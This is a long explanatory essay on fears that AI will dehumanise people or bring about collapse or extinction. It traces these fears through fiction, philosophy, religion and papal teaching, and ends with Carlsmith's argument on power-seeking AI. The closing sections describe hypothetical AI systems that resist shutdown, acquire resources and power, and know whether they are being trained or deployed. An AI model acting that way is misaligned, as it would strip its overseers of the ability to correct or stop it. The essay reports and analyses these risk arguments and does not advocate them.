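# Fears of dehumanisation and societal collapse from AI: their history, the risk arguments behind them, and their influence on policy and research

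## What the fears are and the terms used for them

People have two broad kinds of fear about artificial intelligence (AI): that it will make human life less human, and that it will bring down societies or end the human species. Both have long appeared in stories about intelligent machines. Since the early 2020s, they have also been reflected in news coverage, opinion polls, legislation and research funding, alongside technical arguments about risk that don't always match them.

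Today's AI models are programs that companies train on very large amounts of text, images and other data until they can converse, write text and computer code, and work through problems. AI agents are models that use tools, such as a web browser or other software, to carry out a task over many steps while a person checks some or none of them.

Two people who tick "worried about AI" on a questionnaire may fear different things. One thinks that AI may kill everyone within her children's lifetime. The other thinks that his children will stop working things out for themselves and will talk to a chatbot instead of making friends, which could happen without anyone dying or society collapsing. Better safeguards against runaway systems would reassure only the first person. A study in which pupils reasoned worse after a year with a chatbot would support the second person's fear but would not affect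 the first person's.

People give both kinds of answer when they describe their fears in their own words. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) sorted the replies of 330 Americans into themes, and a decline in inventive thinking (42 mentions) came up nearly as often as uncontrollable AI (49). Lost jobs came up far more often than either.

### Three senses of dehumanisation

The father might say that AI dehumanises his children. Other people use the same word for quite different complaints.

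Some of these fears concern how people are treated. For example, a bank's scoring program turns a loan applicant into a row of figures, and nobody at the bank hears her explain the missed payment. The bank has treated her as a data point, though she herself has not changed. The anthropologist Beth Singler, in MediaCat's *AI and The Human Narrative*, uses "robomorphisation" to describe seeing human beings as robotic forms that are wholly rational, predictable, and fully described by a few identity markers.

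The father means a loss of capacities. The children themselves change, and this could happen even if everyone around them treated them with perfect respect.

Replacement in human roles is a separate fear. A translator whose clients switch to an AI model keeps her skill, and the clients may still think highly of her, but she loses the role and any sense of being needed that came with it.

The psychologist Nick Haslam, in *Dehumanization* (2006), gave the treatment sense a firmer shape. He argued that nobody can say what dehumanisers deny to others without first saying what humanness is, and he proposed two answers. Some traits are uniquely human, in that they separate people from animals: higher cognition, self-control, refinement, moral sensibility. Other traits make up human nature, in that they are typical of people whether or not other species share them: emotion, warmth, curiosity, agency.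 (Wings, in his comparison, are a core feature of birds but a poor way of telling birds from other creatures.)

People who seem to lack uniquely human traits are seen as like animals, while those who seem to lack human nature are seen as like machines, which are cold, rigid, passive and interchangeable. Haslam finds the animal form mainly in ethnic hatred, where it brings disgust and contempt and places the victims below everyone else. He finds the machine form mainly in medicine and technology, and it usually comes with indifference.

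The evidence for the split is modest but consistent. In three studies, Haslam's group asked participants to rate personality traits on both scales, and the two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. In a test of implicit associations, participants linked artists more with animals and businesspeople more with automata. Fifteen years later, Agadullina (2021) still used the same two forms to organise a review of the field.

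Fears about AI mostly concern the machine form of dehumanisation. Haslam reports that critics of classroom computers in the 1990s already expected less social contact and more standardisation, at the expense of pupils' individuality. The father's complaint, a generation later, is similar. It also involves both of Haslam's categories, since children who stop thinking lose something uniquely human and those who stop making friends lose part of human nature. However, Haslam's model was designed to describe the qualities people deny to others, not those they lose themselves.

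This may be part of why chatbots unsettle people in a way that calculators didn't. According to work by Sherry Turkle that Haslam cites, many adults in the 1970s and 1980s believed that computers lacked emotion, intuition, spontaneity and soul. On that view, a machine could beat people at arithmetic or chess without threatening the essence of humanness. A machine that seems warm and interested is harder to dismiss on those grounds, whether or not it has any of those qualities.

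### Collapse, loss of control, disempowerment and extinction

The mother's fear needs taking apart too, because "AI destroys us" can mean at least four things.

Societal collapse is the lasting breakdown of the institutions that a society depends on. For example, banks, courts and tax offices might all come to run on the same few AI models, which then fail together and leave the state unable to function properly for a generation. Many people would suffer and some would die, but most would survive. In a collection of expert comments from Imagining the Digital Future, the foresight strategist Devin Fidler worries about something similar. He thinks AI is already straining institutions to breaking point, and compares the preoccupation with a runaway doomsday machine to fretting about an asteroid while a wildfire approaches the house.

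Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that matter. An example would be a group of agents that keeps running on rented servers in several countries after the company has ordered a shutdown, because nobody can find all the copies. This is a condition rather than an ending: the company might find the last copy on Thursday. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint, describe control as a comparison between two things that change over time:

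G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. As the authors say, neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand. They add that a widening gap needn't mean control has failed, since the safeguards may still have some margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

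Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic way of regaining it. People might be healthy and well fed, and elections might still take place, while AI systems ran the economy, the ministries and the army. No vote or strike could change what those systems did. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, handing decisions to machines becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have also lost the right to overrule the machines, alternatives to them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Gradual disempowerment is the slow route to this point, without a takeover.

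Extinction means that no humans remain alive. An example is a pandemic, engineered with the help of AI, that leaves no survivors on any continent or island. The example has to be that extreme because people live all over the world in very different circumstances, and some of them could adapt to almost anything. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore set a higher standard for extinction arguments than for collapse arguments. They say an extinction argument must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and evidence that AI could cause severe disruption doesn't explain that.

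These four are distinct fears rather than stages of one worsening process. Disempowerment could arrive without any disaster, and extinction could follow from human misuse of a system that did exactly what its user asked. Even pessimistic writers have different endings in mind. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of the arguments that speakers make about AI risk, includes one chain of reasoning in which AI becomes a successor species and humans end up marginal or obsolete, and a separate one in which all intelligent life and consciousness disappear.

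These fears fall under two broad terms. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a society or the world, including harm from which people could recover. A collapse is catastrophic even if people rebuild within a century, and it is also existential if they can never rebuild.

The father's fear could also fit the definition of existential risk. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning of a "false utopia", a state of affairs that people might judge desirable at the time although things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. If every child everywhere stopped thinking and making friends, and nothing could reverse it, what the father fears would count as an existential risk even if no one died.

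### Four hopes and four fears

The best-known classification of these fears is in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each with a parallel fear.

| Hope | Paired fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives, perhaps without end | Inhumanity: people lose their identity and become more machine than human |
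| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
| Gratification: machines fulfil people's desires, including the desire for company | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: machines give power over others | Uprising: the machines turn on their owners |

In this scheme, a person moves from the left column to the right by losing control. A man who decides which chores to hand to a machine enjoys ease. If his employer decides, he loses his job, possibly to the same machine. Artificial company is a pleasure as long as he can stop using it. A patient who replaces failing organs one after another gains years of life, unless she reaches a point where she no longer has a say in what she is becoming.

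In those cases control passes to an employer, a company or a habit. In an uprising, it passes to the machine. A perfect soldier or servant needs intellect and agency, and, as Dihal puts it in a lecture summary, the qualities that would let machines fulfil our hopes also give them the autonomy to choose otherwise. Cave and Dihal (2018), in *Ancient Dreams of Intelligent Machines*, describe the hope for such machines as a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status".

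Some independent evidence supports the role of control. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report on four expert workshops, cites an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles that found control, or the loss of it, to be a recurring theme in films about AI. The same theme had come up in the Society's public discussions of machine learning.

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) provides a partial test of the pairing. It showed UK respondents all eight ideas as separate statements in random order, and they found gratification and dominance more worrying than exciting, although both were meant as hopes. The paper concludes that people see the common scenario behind each pair. That's plausible for gratification, where the statement described a perfect friend who is always there to listen. It's weaker for dominance because, as the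 paper acknowledges, smarter weapons may frighten people even if they aren't thinking of rebellion. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* (Adams, 2019) argues that hope and fear can't readily be separated where the machine is gendered female, and that the feminine character of assistants such as Siri and Alexa is an attempt to reconcile the two.

The most important gap in the scheme is societal collapse, since none of the four fears is about institutions failing. Yet the fiction contains the idea. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, humanity depends on a vast automated system and worships it, until it fails. The harm comes from that dependence, rather than from machines rebelling or people becoming redundant.

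The scheme has no obvious category for being treated as a data point either. Despite its name, "inhumanity" has little to do with the loan applicant, because Cave and Dihal use it for people who alter themselves in pursuit of longer life. Obsolescence covers the translator, and alienation covers the children who prefer a chatbot to friends. Children who stop thinking fall somewhere between the two. The survey added to the overlap, because its statement for obsolescence mentioned over-reliance on machines and the replacement of humans in "jobs, relationships and socialising". Cave and colleagues describe this as an oversight, and it makes their results for those two fears hard to separate.

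Cave and Dihal's scheme also omits several everyday worries named by the Americans in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*: misinformation, biased systems, lost privacy and conflict between countries. Unlike a robot revolt, these are not stories about intelligent machines. The scheme is based on portrayals in the English-speaking West, so it may fit other places less well.

Finally, the term "uprising" implies that a machine is both powerful and hostile. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) attributes the fear to the idea of a machine that wants something, since one that only knows a lot scares nobody. Most serious writers on AI risk reject the idea of a hostile robot, and their arguments don't assume that the machine is malicious.

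### Frames and moral panics

Two terms from the study of media and society describe how such fears spread. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects a problem, a cause and a remedy. If pupils hand in essays written by a chatbot, one newspaper might present this as cheating, blame dishonest pupils and recommend detection software. Another might present it as the decay of thinking, blame the technology and call for its removal from the classroom. Both reports can be fully accurate, but the father will recognise his fear only in the second, and a reader who has seen only the first may never think of it.

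A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the threat. Sociologists use the term for episodes in which a society fixes on some group or practice as a danger to its values, and it is an obvious label for critics of AI fears to use. But showing that alarm is out of proportion requires measuring both the alarm and the threat. Researchers can measure alarm by counting headlines or polling the public, but the size of the threat from AI is in dispute. Anyone who calls the fear of extinction a moral panic has already judged extinction to be unlikely, and has to defend that judgement on other grounds. The term is easier to apply to a fear about children and chatbots, because researchers can at least measure how the children are doing.

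## Where the fears came from: fiction, philosophy and religion

The fear that machines will replace humanity is about ninety years older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". A largely separate literature deals with the fear that machines will make people less human. Its writers cared more about what was happening to the people who used machines than about what machines might become.

### Machines that replace or overthrow their makers

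In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), Samuel Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had followed the vegetable and animal kingdoms. Butler, then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent the piece to a Christchurch newspaper as a letter signed "Cellarius". He argued that usefulness to people plays the role for machines that natural selection plays for living things. People keep and improve the machines that serve them, so each generation is more capable and more self-regulating than the last. He predicted that machines would eventually have a power that would be to them "what intellect has been to the human race".

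Humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would need people to feed and repair them, and he thought we might be better off than in our wild state. In this story, people lose their place through a long series of sensible improvements, without anyone being killed, which is close to gradual disempowerment.

His remedy was "war to the death" against every machine. He argued that anyone who called this impossible proved that human servitude to machines had already begun. It's hard to tell how seriously he meant any of it, since the letter also describes the knob at the bottom of his tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ. But he reworked the argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have destroyed their machines to avoid such servitude.

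Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) turned the fear into a story of violent revolt and introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. The robots are artificial workers made of synthetic flesh, without feelings or anything else the factory thinks a worker doesn't need. Employers buy them to replace workers, governments buy them as soldiers, and people, who no longer have much to do, stop having children. Then Helena, a visitor who pities the robots, persuades one of the factory's scientists to make some of them more like humans. These robots come to hate their masters and lead a revolt that kills everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Humanity was already dying out by then, so the play depicts human obsolescence as well as a robot uprising.

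Alan Turing, who had worked out much of the theory behind the modern computer, saw a danger in thinking machines but did not suppose they would hate us. In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a lecture from about 1951, he reasoned that they would soon surpass us because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we should expect them "to take control" at some stage, and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. He based this prediction on the machines' greater ability and didn't explain why they would want control or how they would get it. In a BBC talk in 1951 he considered switching off the power at strategic moments, and thought that even if this worked we should "feel greatly humbled" as a species. He thought that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

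Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described how a machine could do harm without hatred or ambition. His article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960) concerns machines that act too fast for people to interrupt. He argued that we had better be sure the purpose we put into such a machine is the one we really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". His example was a machine that learns to win war games. If the rules for victory differ from what the country needs, the machine may do exactly what its makers specified and win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener also thought, as Dihal later would, that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together.

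I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added speed. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. The rest follows in a few steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
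3. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was hopeful in 1965. His article opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), by 1998 Good suspected that the word "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

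Bill Joy brought the argument to a wide readership in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers couldn't dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying microbe or machine could spread from a single accident, and making one might require knowledge rather than a factory or rare materials. Joy proposed giving up some lines of research altogether.

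Joy also quoted a passage about people gradually becoming so dependent on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. He had found it persuasive before he learned that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski's reasoning is much the same as in Butler's joke about servitude, but he meant it seriously.

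Of these six writers, only Čapek described a danger that depended on machines hating people. Computer scientists mostly took up the arguments of Wiener and Good.

### Machines that make people less human

E. M. Forster wrote "The Machine Stops" (1909) as a reply to the cheerful futures of H. G. Wells. In the story, people live underground, each in a single room where buttons supply food, music, medicine and conversation. Vashti gives lectures through the Machine and has thousands of acquaintances, but she dreads visiting her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world and asks to see her "not through the Machine". People find touch disgusting and first-hand experience vulgar, and the authorities kill strong babies because athletes would be unhappy living this way.

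So the losses come first and cause the collapse. No single person understands the whole Machine any longer, and when the part that carries out repairs begins to fail, people complain for a while and then get used to the worse service. Almost everyone dies at the end, but some exiles survive on the surface. Forster's story suggests one way the father's fear and the mother's fear might be connected: people who have lost the ability to look after themselves can't cope when the system fails. But Forster was writing fiction, and he could decide that nobody would preserve the knowledge needed to repair the Machine.

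In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), usually translated as *The Obsolescence of Human Beings*, the German philosopher Günther Anders described visiting an exhibition of machinery with a friend who hid his hands behind his back when faced with such well-made things. Anders called this "Promethean shame". People can feel it without the machines doing anything, because it comes from comparing themselves with their products, finding themselves badly designed, and wishing they too had been manufactured.

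Anders thought the same gap between people and products lay behind the danger of nuclear war. He argued that we can make things whose effects we can't imagine, so we fear them too little. He called this condition blindness to the apocalypse.

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program of the kind he later warned about. It imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning a person's statements back into questions. His secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists proposed developing such programs for hospitals, where one computer might treat hundreds of patients an hour.

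In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum gave two reasons against using computers as therapists. First, he argued that a therapist helps by sharing to some degree in the patient's experience, and a computer has had no childhood, body or losses from which to understand it. Second, he thought it wrong to give a computer a role that depends on respect, understanding and love between people, even if the program worked. He asked what a psychiatrist must think of his patients if he sees himself as "an information processor following rules".

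The first argument has become weaker as the technology has improved, at least where it implies that a computer couldn't respond helpfully. ELIZA matched words, while today's chatbots can follow a long and complicated account of someone's life. The second argument doesn't depend on how good the program is, so a better chatbot doesn't refute it. Someone can still reject it, for instance by arguing that we owe a patient with no therapist some kind of help before we owe her a human therapist.

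### The first popular technological apocalypse

Most of these writers had small audiences at first. Ben Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) that the general public did not fear destruction by technology until after the First World War. Earlier Christian movements awaited the end of the world, but they expected Christ to bring it about and a permanent utopia to follow. In the nineteenth century, some intellectuals worried that industrial society would run out of coal, but few other people shared the worry.

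After the war, by contrast, fear that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation was widespread. Landau-Taylor finds it in a book on the history of mining, in Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930), where poison gas kills the population of Europe, and in a 1932 parliamentary debate in which Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. He also links it to the League of Nations and the naval disarmament treaty. He explains the fear by arguing that many people had believed humanity was progressing beyond such slaughter, and the war destroyed that belief.

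None of this was about thinking machines. Butler had already imagined people losing out to machinery, and Forster had imagined them dying when it failed, but a letter to a colonial newspaper and a story in a small magazine don't show that the fear was popular. Wells's *The War in the Air* (1908) is harder to reconcile with Landau-Taylor's argument. In this novel by one of the best-known authors of the day, fleets of airships bomb the world's cities, and money, trade and government then collapse. Readers had therefore met the idea six years before the First World War, but the war could still have changed how many of them believed it.

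It is hard to establish whether the public believed it, because there were no opinion polls and Landau-Taylor cites only authors and politicians. (He also calls Clement Attlee Prime Minister in 1932, thirteen years before Attlee took office.) His claim is plausible if it means that fear of technological destruction became a normal subject of public discussion after 1918. *R.U.R.*, in which a factory sells robots to governments as soldiers, belongs to that period.

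### Prophecy, anxiety and ancestry

Some scholars see an older, religious source for these ideas. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci argued in "Apocalyptic AI" (2008), and in a 2010 book of the same title, that popular writing about AI repeats the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. In those texts, believers feel out of place in a corrupt world, God replaces it with a perfect one, and the righteous rise in new, glorified bodies. Geraci found the same sequence in the writing of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In their version, the corrupt world is one of ageing flesh and slow brains, evolution or technological progress takes God's place in bringing about a new world of machine intelligence, and people enter that world by moving their minds into computers.

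The likeness is real, and in places very close. But Geraci studied mostly optimists who looked forward to the change, so his thesis is better evidence about the hope of immortality than about the fear of extinction. Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) extends the comparison to people who expect disaster, using a six-stage pattern: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. The technologist who makes AI safe is the saviour in this pattern.

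The comparison is weaker here. Someone who thinks superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone need not believe that paradise requires a disaster first, and would be happy if nobody built it. Wiener's article warns of a threat but describes no utopia.

Beth Singler, the anthropologist who coined "robomorphisation", studied transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. At a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, she found about 60 people, most of them young white men, discussing how technology might end suffering and death. One speaker wanted to "recalibrate" human beings so that they would be happier from birth. When audience members brought up *Brave New World*, he replied that happier people would be more active and curious rather than more docile.

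Singler's other case was LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, which she read without taking part. In 2010 a user suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it could exist but didn't help create it. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post. The idea, known as Roko's basilisk, distressed some readers. Singler has compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that it's prudent to believe in God in case he exists.

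She treats the conference as an example of hope and the forum as an example of despair, and finds anxiety about the human condition beneath both. Her method shows how such beliefs feel to the people who hold them and how hope and dread can draw on the same ideas, but one conference and one forum are too small a sample to show how common the beliefs are. Finding that people are anxious also doesn't settle whether their fears are justified.

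Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, proposed a more recent and more political origin for these fears in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four look forward to a future transformed by technology, rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to the interests of future generations.

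Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and ideals, and that they descend from early twentieth-century eugenics. One link they cite is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They think the movements drive companies to build AI that can do everything, which nobody can test properly, and distract attention from harm to people with little power. They place people who fear extinction in the same tradition as those who want to build superintelligence quickly.

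The shared membership and funding are easy to document, and they help explain why some young AI companies talked about extinction from the start. Critics object to what Gebru and Torres infer from this. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, compared the thesis to a conspiracy theory in a 2023 essay and argued that it leaves out transhumanism's left-wing strands. The label also covers both people who want to stop building advanced AI and people who want to speed it up, so you can't infer from it which policy someone supports. Nor does the fear of losing control depend on these movements. Wiener reached it by thinking about machines that learn games, before most of the seven movements existed, and the soundness of his argument doesn't depend on whether transhumanists also make it.

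### The popes on AI and dehumanisation

The Catholic Church has since produced the most prominent religious statement on dehumanisation by AI, the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026). An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out teaching for the whole Church, and Leo XIV addressed this one to "all men and women of goodwill" as well. He signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour, and published it ten days later.

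Leo writes that "new forms of dehumanization" threaten human dignity in the era of AI. He describes the general risk as building a future that excludes God and "reduces the other to a means", an old temptation that he says now "takes on a technical guise". He identifies the new forms in particular areas of life, and they cover all three senses of dehumanization.

Most of Leo's fears are about how people are treated. Automated systems may decide who gets a job, a loan or a public service without mercy or a chance of appeal. Leo also includes the people AI depends on, such as poorly paid workers who label data and filter disturbing material, and children who work in dangerous conditions to supply minerals for the hardware. Criminal networks use online platforms to treat trafficking victims as "packages", and AI may reduce people killed in war to data.

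Leo also fears that ready-made answers may weaken people's judgement and creativity. He worries less that people will mistake artificial companions for human beings than that they may "lose the very desire to form genuine human connections", which is almost exactly the father's fear. On the replacement of workers, he argues that a society with work for only a few would impoverish everyone else even if it gave them money, because people also find responsibility and company in work.

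Paragraphs 115 to 118 turn to ideas. Leo describes transhumanism as the wish to enhance human beings through technology. Posthumanism, in its more radical forms, goes further and looks forward to a merging of humans, machines and the environment, perhaps even a new stage of evolution. He admits that both names cover many different positions. His objection is to the picture of humanity behind them rather than to any particular device:

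- If people treat the human being as something to perfect or surpass, they will find it easier to accept that some lives are less useful or less worthy.
- They may then justify "necessary sacrifices" for the sake of progress, and the most vulnerable will bear them.
- Illness, age and dependence are also more than defects, since people learn compassion and form relationships through them.

Gebru and Torres, arguing from the history of eugenics rather than from belief in God, also fear that a programme to improve the human species will end up ranking people.

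A transhumanist could answer that the first step is a prediction about psychology and may be false, since doctors treat blindness as a defect without thinking less of blind people. Leo agrees that it's right to relieve suffering, so he needs a way to distinguish relief from enhancement, and the distinction isn't obvious for a drug that slows ageing. His fuller answer is that people do go beyond their nature, but through God's grace. Readers who don't share his faith can still accept his warning about ranking lives.

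Leo's best-known phrase is his call to "disarm" AI, which partly refers to weapons. Elsewhere in the encyclical, he rules out leaving lethal decisions to machines and demands that people be able to reconstruct how a military system reached its decision. But in paragraph 110 he also describes an economic and intellectual arms race for stronger algorithms and larger datasets. Disarming AI means giving up the assumption that technical power "automatically confers the right to govern", breaking monopoly control, and opening the technology to public debate. Leo says this doesn't mean rejecting technology, though he supports slower adoption at times.

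Leo takes a similar line on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. Wiener asked whether a machine would pursue the purpose we really want, and Leo asks who "we" are. He argues that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what its morality is. Solving Wiener's problem would not solve this one and might make it worse, since an obedient machine gives its owner more power than an unreliable one.

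Two Vatican departments issued the note *Antiqua et Nova* in January 2025, under Pope Francis. It carries less authority than an encyclical. *Antiqua et Nova* begins with what intelligence is, and argues that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but lacks "the ability to think", because human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body, relationships and a desire for truth. Its treatment of superintelligence is brief and detached. It reports that some people fear superintelligence could one day "eclipse the human person" while others welcome the prospect, then turns to what the word "intelligence" means.

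Leo XIV repeats the contrast between human and artificial intelligence but gives much more space to ownership, labour and war. He adds that developers cultivate these systems more than they build them, and that much of the systems' inner workings remains unknown even to the people who design them.

The encyclical is an authoritative source on what the Church teaches, but weaker evidence on whether the harms are happening. Leo cites no study, for example, when he writes that many educators already report signs of dehumanisation in people who know many things but lack direction.

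### What the likeness to prophecy proves

The likeness between AI warnings and religious prophecy does not support Thelot's conclusion that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as signs of "repressed ancient anxieties". One of Thelot's examples of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. A real asteroid on course for Earth would also involve a prophecy, a threat to human survival and an appeal to experts to save us, and governments would still be right to divert it. Similarly, Leo builds his encyclical around the Tower of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem, but this biblical form has no bearing on whether data workers receive low wages.

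People who grew up with stories of judgement and salvation already know how a story about superintelligence should go. That familiarity may make the story easier to remember and pass on, and more satisfying than one about banks failing together. It may also make the people who tell it too ready to expect a single decisive moment. These are good reasons to check the argument carefully, but they don't show whether it is right.

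Landau-Taylor's argument in Palladium is of this general kind, but stronger because it appeals to a track record. He lists predictions that nuclear war, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming would destroy civilisation, and none of them has. He thinks that the public wants such stories, that their writers repeatedly treat a disaster that is possible in principle as one that is coming soon, and that people lose interest after waiting twenty or thirty years. He grants that each prediction must be judged on its own merits, and that our power to destroy has grown since 1918.

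The record is less damning than it looks. Some of the predictions were conditional. Nobody has fought a large nuclear war, so the prediction that one would end civilisation remains untested. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Other dangers shrank because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor himself credits new filters, treatment plants and substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, many of which governments required. A correct prediction of human extinction could never appear in the record, because nobody would survive to add it. Past survival is therefore weaker evidence about the risk of extinction than about the risk of collapse, which leaves survivors.

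The record does give reason to doubt confident dates. The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected mass starvation in the 1970s, and Good expected his ultraintelligent machine before 2000. A vivid scenario is therefore not enough reason to believe that disaster will arrive in a particular year. The twentieth century ended without an intelligence explosion, which refuted Good's date but did not settle whether machines that design better machines would escape human control. That depends on whether the steps of his argument hold.

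## Which risk argument stands behind each fear

Good's three steps explain how machines might come to surpass people, but not why such machines would harm anyone. Later writers have offered several explanations. The fears of a robot revolt, of becoming useless and of society falling apart each have a serious argument behind them, but each argument differs from the fear at some step.

Only the link between the fear of uprising and the AI takeover argument has much support in the literature. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the takeover argument back to Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good. The other pairings below are interpretations, based on what each fear and argument is about. The works that present these arguments don't match them to Cave and Dihal's fears.

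### Uprising and power-seeking AI

In the popular version, a machine wakes up, comes to hate its makers and attacks them. The serious version is about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set it out in unusual detail for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems with three properties:

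- They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion.
- They make plans and carry them out.
- They understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people.

His argument has six premises about the years up to 2070. He gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the probability that all six are true. The last column below is calculated from his figures.

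| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Final result if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
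| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. Doubling only his figure for premise 3 raises the result to about 10%, while lowering only his premise 5 figure to 10% gives 1.3%. When he tried low and high estimates for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

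The calculation is more useful for locating a disagreement than for measuring the risk. A reader who is now certain that companies will build such systems by 2070 should raise the total only to about 8%, if she accepts Carlsmith's other figures. Premises 3 and 5 matter more. He also warns that people who multiply many steps may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and may get a low number just because there are many steps. He tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits he was used to thinking in terms of six by then.

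The popular fear and the argument differ at premise 4, on why a machine would seek power. In films, it does so because it resents being a servant, whereas Carlsmith argues that power is useful for almost any goal. For example, a system told to maximise a company's profits over ten years can't do so if someone switches it off, and it can do more with extra money and computers. It therefore has reasons to prevent a shutdown and to acquire those resources. Whether it acts on these reasons depends on what training has made it aim for and on who is watching.

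Nick Bostrom expressed the general idea in two theses, which Kasirzadeh summarises. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very intelligent machine won't necessarily share our goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone because people might turn it off and their bodies contain usable material.

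Carlsmith's argument doesn't require the system to be malicious or conscious. He says it doesn't have to hate people and might harm them only because they are in its way, and consciousness isn't one of his three properties. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises and adds that some systems will be aware that they are AI systems, and of whether they are in training or in use. A system could have this information without feeling anything, though the description may sound like a machine becoming conscious.

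AI systems might take power without anything that looks like an uprising. Carlsmith's list of ways to gain power includes hacking and weapons, but also investing, selling useful services and paying people to work. Many systems could gain power in these ways at once without any one of them ruling the world. Carlsmith points out that no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees are powerless beside us. He gives this comparison limited weight, since chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

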